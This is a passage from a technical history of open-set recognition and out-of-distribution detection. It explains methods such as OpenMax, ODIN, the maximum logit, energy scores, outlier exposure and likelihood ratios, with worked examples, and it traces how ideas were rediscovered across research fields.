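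The 1-vs-set machine was built for support vector machines, which neural networks were replacing. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) brought open-set recognition to neural networks. Boult had also worked on the 2013 definition. The paper's method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax function at the end of a trained network and gives a share of the probability to an added "unknown" class.

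Before use, OpenMax needs a model of how far the members of each class normally stray from the average:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and keep those it classifies correctly. Record the logits of each picture as a list, which Bendale and Boult call the activation vector.
2. For each class, average these lists to get a mean activation vector.
3. Measure how far each picture of the class lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.

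The Weibull distribution is a standard model for extreme values. For a picture at distance t from a class mean, it gives the probability that the picture is an outlier for that class:

W(t) = 1 − exp(−[(t − τ)/λ]^κ)

The fit determines the shift τ, the scale λ and the shape κ. (The printed algorithm leaves out the "1 −", but the text calls for the distribution function given here. Without it, the pictures closest to the mean would look like the outliers.)

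OpenMax then treats a new picture as follows:

1. Rank the classes by their logits and take the top α of them, for example the top ten.
2. Give the class at rank i the weight ωᵢ = 1 − [(α − i)/α] × Wᵢ, where Wᵢ is its outlier probability. Classes below the top α keep a weight of 1.
3. Multiply each logit vᵢ by its weight. Add up what this removes, vᵢ × (1 − ωᵢ), over all classes, and use the total as the logit of the unknown class.
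4. Apply softmax to the known classes and the unknown class together. Reject the picture if "unknown" wins, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

The factor (α − i)/α makes the correction smaller for lower-ranked classes, because Bendale and Boult expected the distances to be informative only for the top few.

Suppose a network has ten classes and α is 10. An image of an airplane, which is not one of the classes, gets a logit of 8 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.98. If the airplane's logits lie so far from the means for "dog" and "cat" that W is 0.95 for each, the weight of "dog" is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145, and its logit falls from 8 to 1.16. The weight of "cat" is 0.24, and its logit falls from 4 to 0.96. The 9.88 removed from these two logits becomes the logit of the unknown class, which gets a probability above 0.99.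 An image of a real dog might have the same logits for "dog" and "cat", but other logits that fit the usual pattern for dogs. W might then be 0.02 for "dog" and 0.95 for "cat", and OpenMax would classify the image as a dog with a probability of 0.99.

OpenMax uses the whole pattern of logits, not just the highest one. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, also raises the logits of other sharks, whales and large fish. This helps OpenMax detect fooling images, which other researchers had made to get confident answers from a network even though people see nothing meaningful in them. These images raise the logit of one class without reproducing the usual pattern among related classes. One had a softmax probability of 1.0 for "baseball", which OpenMax reduced to 0.00. An unknown species of shark is harder to detect because it may produce much the same pattern as a known one, so Bendale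 and Boult also kept the threshold on the winning probability.

They also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, with distances measured between activation vectors instead of pixels. OpenMax therefore limits which activation vectors the system accepts, but the network could still give pictures of an unknown class the same activation vectors as pictures of a known one.

The experiment used AlexNet, a popular network already trained on the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition. The test set contained 50,000 pictures from those classes, 15,000 fooling images and 15,000 pictures from 360 categories that the competition had used in 2010 and then dropped. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 pictures correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Later that year, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the same comparison method, a threshold on the maximum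 softmax probability, as a baseline.

OpenMax still used some outside data. Bendale and Boult recommended choosing the final threshold, the number of distances in the Weibull fit, and α through a search that used training pictures and a sample of open-set pictures.

### Safety researchers describe distributional change

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) listed five research problems related to accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. One was "robustness to distributional change". The paper's running example was a cleaning robot. Harsh materials that work on a factory floor could do harm in an office, and a robot that had never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap.

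"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described the problem with two distributions. Developers train a model on p₀ and deploy it on p*, which may differ from p₀ and for which they have few or no labels. The model should often perform well on p*, and it should detect when it is performing badly, so that it could act cautiously or request human input.

The passage names change detection, anomaly detection, hypothesis testing and transfer learning as relevant areas, and mentions "several others" without naming them. Change detection looks for the moment when a series of measurements starts to follow a different distribution. Transfer learning reuses what a model learned on one task for another. Amodei and colleagues cited three works for change detection and anomaly detection together, and all three are about change detection. The passage does not mention open-set recognition, novelty detection or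 reject options.

Most of the methods Amodei and colleagues discussed don't examine inputs one at a time. One group relies on the assumption that the correct label for a given input stays the same, p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), and only the mix of inputs changes. Developers can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that examples more common in p* than in p₀ count for more. Amodei and colleagues warned that nobody can test this assumption without labels from p*, so a system that relies on it could fail silently. Another approach, unsupervised risk estimation, uses unlabelled data from p* to estimate a model's error rate there. It could show that a classifier is failing on pictures from a new camera, for example, but not which pictures to reject.

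This partly explains the gap in the list of fields. Someone who frames the problem as a change in the whole distribution will think of statistics and econometrics before face recognition. But the pet is a new class of object in the robot's world, and researchers in open-set recognition had been working on new classes for years.

### Two detection tasks in one paper

Four months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel cited *Concrete Problems* to explain why it matters to know when a model is wrong. They studied how to predict whether a classifier's answer is wrong and how to detect whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, using the maximum softmax probability for both. Salehi and Mirzaei credit them with coining the name "out-of-distribution detection", though *Concrete Problems* had already discussed how to respond "when out-of-distribution".

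Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the score on pictures, text and speech. The table gives some of the AUROC values for pictures and text.

| Training data | Right vs wrong answers | Familiar vs foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 95% (photographs of scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 87% | 91% (photographs of scenes) |
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 96% (handwritten characters), 85% (printed characters) |
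| Film reviews | 82% | 95% (product reviews) |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | 89% | 75% (posts from 5 other newsgroups) |
| Newspaper text, labelled by part of speech | 96% | 80% (tweets), 61% (blogs) |

The score was weakest for blogs, whose style is close to that of newspapers, and for the newsgroup posts, which came from the same collection as the training data. In speech recognition, the AUROC was 98% to 100% for speech with added background noise, such as traffic or restaurant chatter, but 85% for Chinese speech given to a recogniser trained on English.

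A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flags that are correct. For detecting misread handwritten digits, it was 48%, so on average about half of the flagged digits were ones the network had read correctly. Random flagging would have scored 1.7%, because the network made few errors.

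The paper is inconsistent about whether the familiar side of the foreign-input test includes pictures that the network misclassified. According to one passage, it includes only correctly classified pictures, but according to another, it includes all test pictures. The reported proportions fit the first version, since familiar pictures make up 49% of the test against random noise for CIFAR-10 but 43% for CIFAR-100, where the network makes more errors. Misclassified pictures tend to have low scores, so leaving them out makes the foreign pictures easier to separate. If they are included, the detector has to accept the ambiguous cat from the five-picture example as familiar.

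To show that others could improve on the baseline, Hendrycks and Gimpel added an "abnormality module" to the network. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the input from the network's internal representation, and then a small scorer to tell clean training examples from artificially distorted ones. On a second speech network, the average AUROC for foreign inputs rose from 80% to 97%, even though the test used different kinds of noise from the training. Open-set researchers might have hesitated to train on abnormal examples because they wanted to bound open space risk, which Hendrycks and Gimpel were not trying to do.

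### ODIN drops the classes from the problem

A year later, Liang and colleagues kept only the task of detecting foreign inputs and stated it formally. A network is trained on images drawn from a distribution P, then tested on a mixture of images from P and from a different distribution Q. The task is to decide, given only the image, whether it came from P.

This statement doesn't mention classes. If P consists of daylight photographs and Q of night photographs, a night photograph of a dog is out of distribution, and the detector should flag it. Scheirer and colleagues defined their problem in terms of known and unknown classes, so their system should accept the same photograph if dog is a known class. Once Liang and colleagues' detector accepts an image, the original network classifies it as before, and they don't count a wrong answer against the detector.

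Formally, this is the choice between known and novel inputs that Bishop analysed in the 1990s, with Q as the density of novel inputs. Bishop assumed that Q is flat, whereas Liang and colleagues left it unspecified. Their version is more general, but no single detector is best for every Q. Results hold for the outside datasets tested, and how far they carry over to others is an open question.

Their detector, ODIN, changes the maximum softmax probability in two ways. First, it divides all logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A high temperature makes all the probabilities nearly equal, but it can also change which of two pictures scores higher. Suppose a picture of a dog gets logits of 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for "truck", while a foreign picture gets 5, 2 and 2. At a temperature of 1, the foreign picture wrongly scores higher, with 0.91 against the dog's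 0.73. At 1,000, the dog correctly scores higher, with 0.3346 against 0.3340. At a temperature of 1, the high logit for "cat" greatly lowers the dog's score. At a high temperature, the score depends mostly on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 5.5 for the dog and 3 for the foreign picture.

The other change shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the score. Liang and colleagues found that this tends to raise the scores of familiar pictures more than those of unfamiliar ones. The method needs no retraining.

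ODIN reduced the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped TinyImageNet pictures. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the rate fell from 67.8% to 17.3%. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's parameters T and ε using 1,000 pictures from each outside dataset and tested on the rest. They reported that it seemed to matter little which dataset they used for tuning, but the detectors in the main results were tuned on the same kind of pictures they had to reject.

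### Two ways of building a test

By 2021, Yang and colleagues could describe the two fields' ways of choosing unknowns as settled customs. Open-set researchers split one dataset by class, for example training on six of the ten handwritten digits and using the other four as unknowns. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection took their unknowns from a different dataset, for example training on CIFAR-10 and testing against SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

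The same detector can score very differently on the two kinds of test. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues randomly split the classes of CIFAR-100 into 80 for training and 20 as unknowns, as is usual in open-set work. With the same type of network as before, ODIN lowered the false positive rate only from 84.1% to 81.1%. With cropped TinyImageNet images as the unknowns instead, ODIN lowered that network's rate from 72.9% to 22.7%.

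One reason is that pictures from another dataset can differ in sharpness, framing or processing as well as in class, and a detector can respond to these differences without recognising that the object is new. Liang and colleagues prepared the TinyImageNet pictures in two ways, by cutting out a small patch or by shrinking the whole picture. For the network trained on all of CIFAR-100, ODIN's false positive rate was 17.3% with patches and 44.3% with shrunken pictures, although both sets came from the same photographs. The patches lack the overall layout of the training pictures, and they were also farther from CIFAR-100 by a statistical measure of distance between datasets.

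A split by class removes most of these differences, which makes it a cleaner test of detecting new classes. But it only covers unknowns that resemble the training data in everything except class. A deployed system will also receive screenshots, blurred pictures and other inputs that such a split doesn't contain.

These customs do not go back to the founding papers. Scheirer and colleagues took their unknown objects from a different dataset, but in their face test they held out people from a single collection. Hendrycks and Gimpel used separate datasets and also held out newsgroups and news topics. Salehi and Mirzaei say one practical reason for reusing existing datasets was that earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data. Combining public datasets took little work, and others could repeat it.

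The fields also reported different numbers. Scheirer and colleagues rejected accuracy as a measure because a classifier that finds one of 100 target pictures and correctly rejects 100,000 others is 99.9% accurate. They used the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of accepted pictures that are correct) with recall (the share of target pictures found):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

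That classifier has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01, so its F-measure is only 0.02. Hendrycks and Gimpel objected to accuracy for much the same reason, but chose AUROC. Unlike AUROC, the F-measure depends on a threshold and, in Bendale and Boult's version, also counts mistakes among the known classes. OpenMax's F-measure of 0.595 on ImageNet therefore couldn't be compared with an AUROC of 95% on CIFAR-10, even if the images had been the same. A direct comparison required running both fields' methods on the same benchmark.

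### Who cited whom

The reference lists of the five papers show a gap between the fields from the start. The two open-set papers came too early to cite work on out-of-distribution detection. The other three could have cited work on open-set recognition, but none did. *Concrete Problems* has 170 references, and none is an open-set paper. Hendrycks and Gimpel do not cite Chow, whose rule uses the same score as their baseline. They suggest that future detectors might distinguish a "known-unknown" from an "unknown-unknown". Bendale and Boult had already used these terms, citing the memoir of Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary.

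Liang and colleagues cited older work, including the 2014 review of novelty detection by Pimentel and colleagues and Chow's 1970 paper. But they listed Chow's paper among conventional methods for detecting out-of-distribution examples in low-dimensional data, a task for which Chow's rule is unreliable.

Work on open-set recognition also left out relevant earlier research. Scheirer and colleagues cite Tax and Duin, some work on novelty detection, and the one-class support vector machine, which they describe as designed for the open-set problem. They also discuss a 2008 paper on reject options, correctly noting that its purpose is to reject uncertain cases rather than unknown classes. But they cite neither Chow nor Dubuisson and Masson, who had combined both kinds of rejection in 1993. They also omit Smyth and Mellstrom's 1992 classifier, which could reject faults from classes absent in training.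 They cite Bishop, but for a general textbook rather than for novelty detection.

A missing citation doesn't prove that the researchers didn't know of the work, and reference lists from 2013 to 2017 don't show how much the two fields read each other's work later. Papers from both fields, by Bendale and Boult, Hendrycks and Gimpel, and Liang and colleagues, cite the 2015 paper on fooling images by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. Its demonstration that networks can be overconfident prompted work in both fields, but each looked for a remedy in its own earlier literature.

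## Methods found more than once under different names

Showing that researchers repeated each other's work requires matching methods, not just missing citations. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) set a strict test, calling two scores equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every possible pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. They prove that this happens exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other. A probability and its logarithm are equivalent, for instance, because they rank any set of pictures the same way. Equivalent scores also have the same false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, so swapping one for the other doesn't change results on the usual measures.

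### The highest class probability

Chow's rule of 1957 rejects an input x when its highest class probability, maxₖ p(k | x), is below a threshold set by the losses assigned to errors and rejections. The softmax outputs of a neural network are estimates of these probabilities, so a threshold on the highest output is Chow's rule applied to estimates.

Engineers who worked on reject options knew this in the 1990s. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv say the score had been part of neural-network "folklore" for years, and they credit papers from 1995 and 2000, by two Italian groups with members in common, with stating it explicitly. Geifman and El-Yaniv named the score softmax response and cited Chow. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification*, a 2019 paper from the same field, also names Chow's work as the first on the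 subject.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested the score on deep networks in October 2016, seven months before Geifman and El-Yaniv, and called it the maximum softmax probability. They cited no work on reject options, but cited a 1997 paper on speech recognition for a similar measure, the entropy of the class probabilities. Their experiments on predicting a classifier's errors had in effect tested a reject option without using the term, but Geifman and El-Yaniv did not cite them and wrote that the reject option "so far has not been considered for deep NNs".

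What Geifman and El-Yaniv added was a way to choose the threshold so that the error rate stays below a limit. The user picks the limit and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The algorithm then tries a threshold on labelled pictures that the network did not train on, counts the errors among the accepted ones, and works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If it accepts 1,000 pictures without a single error and δ is 0.001, the bound b solves

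(1 − b)^1000 = 0.001

which gives b = 0.7%. If the bound is below the limit, the algorithm tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Because every attempt is another chance to be lucky, it divides δ by the number of attempts. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1% and δ of 0.001, the resulting classifier accepted 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong.

The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled pictures, so it doesn't cover airplanes shown to a cat-dog classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested foreign inputs like these and found that they tend to score lower than familiar ones. Chow's theory gives no reason to expect this, since it accepts a printed mark of absurd width with near-certainty, as the example of the two characters showed. The three names therefore refer to one score and, when the score is used to catch a classifier's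 errors, to one method. Hendrycks and Gimpel's result on foreign inputs was a new experimental finding.

### The maximum logit and its relatives

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a picture with logits (5, 1, 0) gets the same probabilities as one with (2, −2, −3), where every logit is 3 lower. Several later scores are meant to recover the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

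| Score | Logits (5, 1, 0) | Logits (2, −2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Maximum logit | 5 | 2 |
| Negative energy | 5.02 | 2.02 |
| Average gap between the top logit and the others | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit to fix a problem that the maximum softmax probability has with large sets of classes. ImageNet, for example, contains many breeds of dog. If a familiar dog could belong to either of two breeds, each may get a logit of 10, and the maximum softmax probability drops to about 0.5. The detector then flags the dog as foreign, although only its breed is uncertain. The maximum logit stays at 10. It raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% for a network trained on the 365 scene types of Places365, but by only 0.14 points on the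 ten classes of CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues said they were not claiming a mathematical innovation, only a strong baseline whose strength was not apparent in small tests.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, proposed the same score for open-set work, and their reasons were different. In a network without bias terms, the logit for class k is

zₖ = wₖ · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the list of features that the network computes from the picture and wₖ is the list of weights for class k. Training makes Φ(x) longer for easy pictures, since larger logits for the right class reduce the loss. For hard pictures, which the network may get wrong, large logits are risky, so training keeps Φ(x) shorter. Pictures from new classes tend to resemble the hard ones. They get short feature lists and low logits, and softmax removes much of this difference in size.

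Vaze and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel and several later papers on out-of-distribution detection, but not the paper that had proposed the maximum logit about two years earlier. They even ran the score on out-of-distribution benchmarks and listed it there as their own. This is the clearest duplicate of all: the formulas are identical, so the two scores rank every set of pictures in the same way. The explanation in terms of feature length was new, however. (Both papers went through revisions, so the two-year gap is approximate.)

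The maximum logit isn't better than the maximum softmax probability for every purpose. In one of Vaze and colleagues' tests, switching to the maximum logit raised the AUROC for detecting new classes from 68.9% to 69.6%, but lowered a measure that also counts mistakes among the known classes from 51.4% to 50.7%.

Between the two papers, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, had proposed a score that is nearly the same. The energy of an input, a term borrowed from physics, is low for familiar inputs, so its negative serves as the score:

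−E(x) = log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The sum includes the exponential of the largest logit, and none of its K terms exceeds that one. Taking logarithms gives

max z ≤ −E(x) ≤ max z + log K

With three classes the scores differ by at most 1.1, but with a thousand classes by up to 6.9. They can also disagree about the order of two pictures. Logits of (5, 5, 5) give a negative energy of 6.10 and logits of (5.5, 0, 0) give 5.51, so the energy score favours one picture and the maximum logit the other. The full definition has a temperature T:

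−E(x) = T × log[exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

The energy score and the maximum logit differ by at most T × log K, where T is the temperature and K is the number of classes. This bound approaches zero as T does, so the maximum logit is a limiting case of the energy score. Vaze and colleagues cited the energy paper but did not point out the connection.

Liu and colleagues also derived the relation between the energy and the older softmax score:

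log(maximum softmax probability) = max z − [−E(x)]

For the logits (5, 1, 0) this is 5 − 5.025, or −0.025, and exp(−0.025) is again 0.976. Both quantities on the right tend to be higher for familiar pictures, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number from another dataset had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

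Liu and colleagues go further and present the energy as a guide to the density of the inputs. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 3 to all of a picture's logits changes its energy but not its loss. If energy still separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures, the reason must lie in how networks learn. One possible explanation is the length of the feature vectors.

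The average gap in the last row of the table is a more recent proposal, from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). It too has an older relative. ODIN, from 2017, divides the logits by a high temperature before applying softmax. If gⱼ is the gap between the top logit and logit j, then exp(−gⱼ/T) is close to 1 − gⱼ/T at high temperatures, and the maximum softmax probability is close to

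1 / [K − (g₁ + … + g_K)/T]

This rises with the sum of the gaps, and so with their average. If we leave out ODIN's second step, which shifts the pixels, its score approaches the average gap as the temperature rises. The average gap is the same for both pictures in the table, because subtracting 3 from every logit leaves the gaps unchanged.

### Training on outside examples

The scores so far need no outside data, but training on such data also has a long history. In 1993 Bromley and Denker added images of "rubbish" to the training set of a network that read handwritten digits, so that it would learn to reject them. Researchers in both the open-set and out-of-distribution fields took up the idea in 2018, a month apart.

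Dhamija, Günther and Boult published the open-set version in November 2018 in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018). Boult had also worked on OpenMax. Their Entropic Open-Set loss trains the network as usual on known classes, but for each outside example x′ it adds

L(x′) = −(1/K) × [log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)]

This loss is smallest when all K classes get the same probability. If a cat-dog classifier gives an airplane a probability of 0.95 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat", the loss is 1.52. At 0.5 each, it falls to 0.69. Training therefore pushes the network's probabilities for airplanes toward equality, so a threshold on the highest probability can reject them.

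In December 2018 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich published *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Outlier exposure takes whatever loss a detector already uses and adds a second term, weighted by λ, for a collection of outside examples. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the most successful version for classifiers uses the formula above. They trace the formula to Lee and colleagues rather than to either of these papers. Lee and colleagues had presented it earlier in 2018 and applied it to artificial images made by a second network.

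For classifiers, then, the Entropic Open-Set loss and outlier exposure are the same method up to the weight λ. Their claims differ. The case for outlier exposure rests on an experimental result, that training on one large and varied collection helps a network detect kinds of outsiders it has never seen. Dhamija and colleagues also proposed something that outlier exposure lacks. Their Objectosphere loss adds a penalty on the length of the feature list, written ‖Φ‖:

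- for an outside example, ‖Φ(x′)‖²;
- for a known example, [ξ − ‖Φ(x)‖]² if the length is below a chosen minimum ξ, and nothing otherwise.

The Objectosphere loss adds a term to the Entropic Open-Set loss that pushes the feature vectors of unknown examples towards zero and keeps those of known examples large. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) reports that, in networks trained to identify 20 amino acids from the light they scatter, the extra term cut the share of inconclusive results by 89% compared with the Entropic Open-Set loss alone. In their work on the maximum logit, Vaze and colleagues cite Dhamija and colleagues for the observation that unfamiliar images produce feature vectors of smaller magnitude.

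A network can be given a reject class instead of being taught to be undecided about unfamiliar inputs. It then has K + 1 outputs, the last of which stands for "none of these". Dhamija and colleagues acknowledged considerable earlier work on such a "background or garbage class". In open-set recognition, Neal and colleagues trained a classifier with this extra class in 2018, using generated pictures that resembled the training data but belonged to no known class. In 2021 Thulasidasan and colleagues advocated a reject class for out-of-distribution detection, using real pictures from outside sources.

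### Two quantities behind many methods

A reject class and a loss that rewards indecision look like different ideas. Bitterwolf and colleagues asked what each would compute if training succeeded perfectly, with unlimited data and a network able to represent any function. They found that the scores of several such methods are combinations of two quantities:

- p(in | x), the probability that x comes from the in-distribution data and not from the outside examples;
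- p(k | x, in), the probability of class k if x is in-distribution.

A discriminator, a network trained only to tell inside from outside examples, estimates the first quantity. An ordinary classifier estimates the second. The methods then use one of three scores, where m stands for the largest p(k | x, in):

s₁ = p(in | x)

s₂ = p(in | x) × m

s₃ = p(in | x) × (m − 1/K) + 1/K

A reject class gives s₁ if the score is 1 minus the probability of "none of these", and s₂ if the score is the highest probability among the known classes. Liu and colleagues also trained networks to give outside examples high energy, and the ideal result of that training is equivalent to s₁.

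Outlier exposure gives s₃, for a reason that a single kind of picture can illustrate. Suppose that 60% of the training pictures with a certain appearance come from the cat-dog data, and that 85% of those are dogs. The other 40% are outside examples. For the familiar ones, the best answer is 0.85 for "dog"; for the outside ones, the training target is 0.5. The network can't distinguish them, so its loss is smallest at the weighted average:

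0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.71

The formula for s₃ also gives 0.71. We can compare this dog-like picture with a blurred one that is more likely to come from the cat-dog data but harder to classify.

| | Blurred picture | Dog-like picture |
|---|---|---|
| p(in \| x) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| m | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| s₁ | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| s₂ | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| s₃ | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The scores s₁ and s₂ favour the blurred picture, while s₃ favours the dog-like one. The methods are therefore related but not identical, even with perfect training.

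Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which the difference makes s₃ fail. One-euro coins have a common side, the same in every country, and a national side. A classifier has to name the issuing country from a photograph of one side, and its outside examples are poker chips. For the common side, the best it can do is give every country the same probability. Outlier exposure trains it to give the same answer for a poker chip. With 20 countries, s₃ is 0.05 in both cases, so no threshold can separate them. A discriminator can separate them because a poker chip doesn't look like a coin. The product s₂ also works, because it is 0.05 for the common side and 0 for the chip.

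The methods performed similarly in ordinary tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them with the same networks, outside data and schedule. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, the false positive rate was 60.8% for a plain classifier, 19.5% for outlier exposure, and 19.3% to 19.6% for a reject class, depending on the score. The rate was 18.9% for a discriminator that shared its network with a classifier, and combining the two outputs lowered it to about 18.4%.

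The methods differ more on some individual test sets than on average. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, a reject class scored by s₁ let through 2.4% of house numbers, while outlier exposure let through 9.6%. For pictures from CIFAR-100, which are much more like the training data, the rates were 72.0% and 54.1%. The classifier's uncertainty evidently helps when the outsiders resemble known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear winner but recommended s₂ as the safest choice when the user doesn't know what outsiders to expect.

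Their theory also covers open-set methods, since the Entropic Open-Set loss has the same ideal solution as outlier exposure. But they don't cite Dhamija and colleagues or Bromley and Denker, whose earlier methods belong to the group they unified.

### Density scores and likelihood ratios

The quantity p(in | x) also connects these methods to the density scores of the 1990s. Let r(x) be the likelihood ratio, the density of x in the in-distribution data divided by its density among outsiders:

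r(x) = p_in(x) / p_out(x)

Let r(x) = p_in(x) / p_out(x) be the likelihood ratio between familiar inputs and outsiders, and let λ be the number of outsiders per familiar input. Bayes' rule then gives p(in | x) = r(x) / [r(x) + λ]. This rises with r(x), so a discriminator that outputs p(in | x) ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. If the outsiders are uniform noise, r(x) is proportional to p_in(x), so thresholding the density of the training data is the same as separating that data from the noise.

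Bitterwolf and colleagues use this to explain why density scores do badly on photographs, since there is little reason to think that learning to tell photographs from noise helps to tell one kind of photograph from another. Bishop had already derived the result in 1994, assuming that novel inputs have a constant density. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite that paper as an example of density estimation, but not for this result.

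Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, do credit Bishop with it, and build their argument on it. They start from a 2019 finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that a model that had learned the density of CIFAR-10 pictures gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. Zhang and Wischik argue that this can happen even when the model has learned the density perfectly, whereas many researchers had treated it as a peculiar failure of deep networks.

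Their example needs only the normal distribution. The training data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the outsiders have the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation ε. Under the correct density of the training data, the average log density is

−½ log 2π − ½ for familiar inputs, and

−½ log 2π − ½ε² for outsiders.

If ε is 0.1, these are −1.42 and −0.92, so outsiders look more typical than the training data do. A detector that accepts high densities has an AUROC of 6%, far worse than guessing. The likelihood ratio is

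r(x) = ε × exp[(x²/2) × (1/ε² − 1)]

which is smallest at x = 0 and rises on both sides. Rejecting inputs with a low ratio therefore means rejecting those near the centre, where the outsiders are, and the AUROC becomes 94%. Nalisnick and colleagues had suggested much the same for their pictures: the house numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance.

Density scores can still find outliers. In the example, an input at x = 4 is unusual for this training set, and its density is low. But a density describes only one distribution, so it is a mistake to expect it to separate two. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more outsiders at a given false alarm rate than one based on the likelihood ratio. Computing that ratio requires p_out, which nobody knows in practice.

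According to Zhang and Wischik, several methods that researchers had offered as repairs are likelihood ratios with different substitutes for p_out. Ren and colleagues (2019) disturbed the training pictures so that the background survived but the objects did not, and trained a second density model on the result. Serrà and colleagues (2019) noticed that simple pictures tend to get high densities, and corrected for this by adding the number of bits L(x) that a compression program needs to store the picture:

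S(x) = log₂ p_in(x) + L(x)

Suppose a familiar photograph has a log density of −9,000 and compresses to 8,500 bits, while a house number has a log density of −5,000 and compresses to 4,000 bits. The house number has the higher density, but adding the compressed size, L(x), gives −500 for the photograph and −1,000 for the house number, which correctly ranks the photograph as more familiar. Since adding L(x) is the same as subtracting log₂ 2^(−L(x)), the method amounts to a likelihood ratio in which unfamiliar images have a density proportional to 2^(−L(x)). Serrà and colleagues pointed this out themselves.

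Zhang and Wischik extend the argument to scores based on a classifier's probabilities, and there it loses force. For the entropy H(x) of those probabilities, they define

p_out(x) ∝ exp(H(x)) × p_in(x)

so that the ratio p_in/p_out falls as the entropy rises. But the same trick works for almost any score. Given a positive score s(x), one can set p_out(x) proportional to p_in(x)/s(x), and as long as the result can be scaled into a proper density, the ratio reproduces s(x). For the methods of Ren and Serrà, the substitute for p_out has a meaning of its own, so calling them likelihood ratios explains why they work. For entropy it is only a change of notation, and Zhang and Wischik concede that they don't know what such outsiders would look like.

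### The lags, and what they say about waste

| Idea | Earlier work | Later work | Lag | Did the later work cite the earlier? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the highest class probability | Chow, reject options, 1957 | Hendrycks and Gimpel, out-of-distribution detection, 2016 | 59 years | No | Same method for errors; new use on foreign inputs |
| The same score on deep networks | Hendrycks and Gimpel, October 2016 | Geifman and El-Yaniv, selective classification, May 2017 | 7 months | No, but they cited Chow | Same score; new guarantee |
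| Maximum logit | Hendrycks and colleagues, out-of-distribution detection, 2019 | Vaze and colleagues, open-set recognition, 2021 | About 2 years | No | Same method; new explanation |
| Energy score and maximum logit | Liu and colleagues, out-of-distribution detection, 2020 | Vaze and colleagues, 2021 | 1 year | Yes | Limiting case |
| Training on outside examples | Bromley and Denker, digit recognition, 1993 | Dhamija and colleagues, open-set recognition, 2018 | 25 years | They acknowledged earlier garbage classes in general | Same idea |
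| Uniform probabilities for outside examples | Dhamija and colleagues, November 2018 | Outlier exposure, out-of-distribution detection, December 2018 | 1 month | Too close together to matter | Same loss for classifiers |
| Density as a test against uniform outsiders | Bishop, novelty detection, 1994 | Bitterwolf and colleagues, out-of-distribution detection, 2022 | 28 years | Yes, but not for this result | Same result |

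The longest lags between discovery and rediscovery are not the best evidence of wasted work. Researchers in 2016 still had to run experiments to learn how deep networks score photographs unlike their training data, and knowing that the formula came from Chow's paper would have saved very little of that work. The maximum logit is one line of code, so reinventing it took almost no effort. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it mainly on large sets of classes and on street scenes, while Vaze and colleagues tested it mainly on classes held out from training. The two groups also reached the same score by different arguments, which is some reason to trust it.

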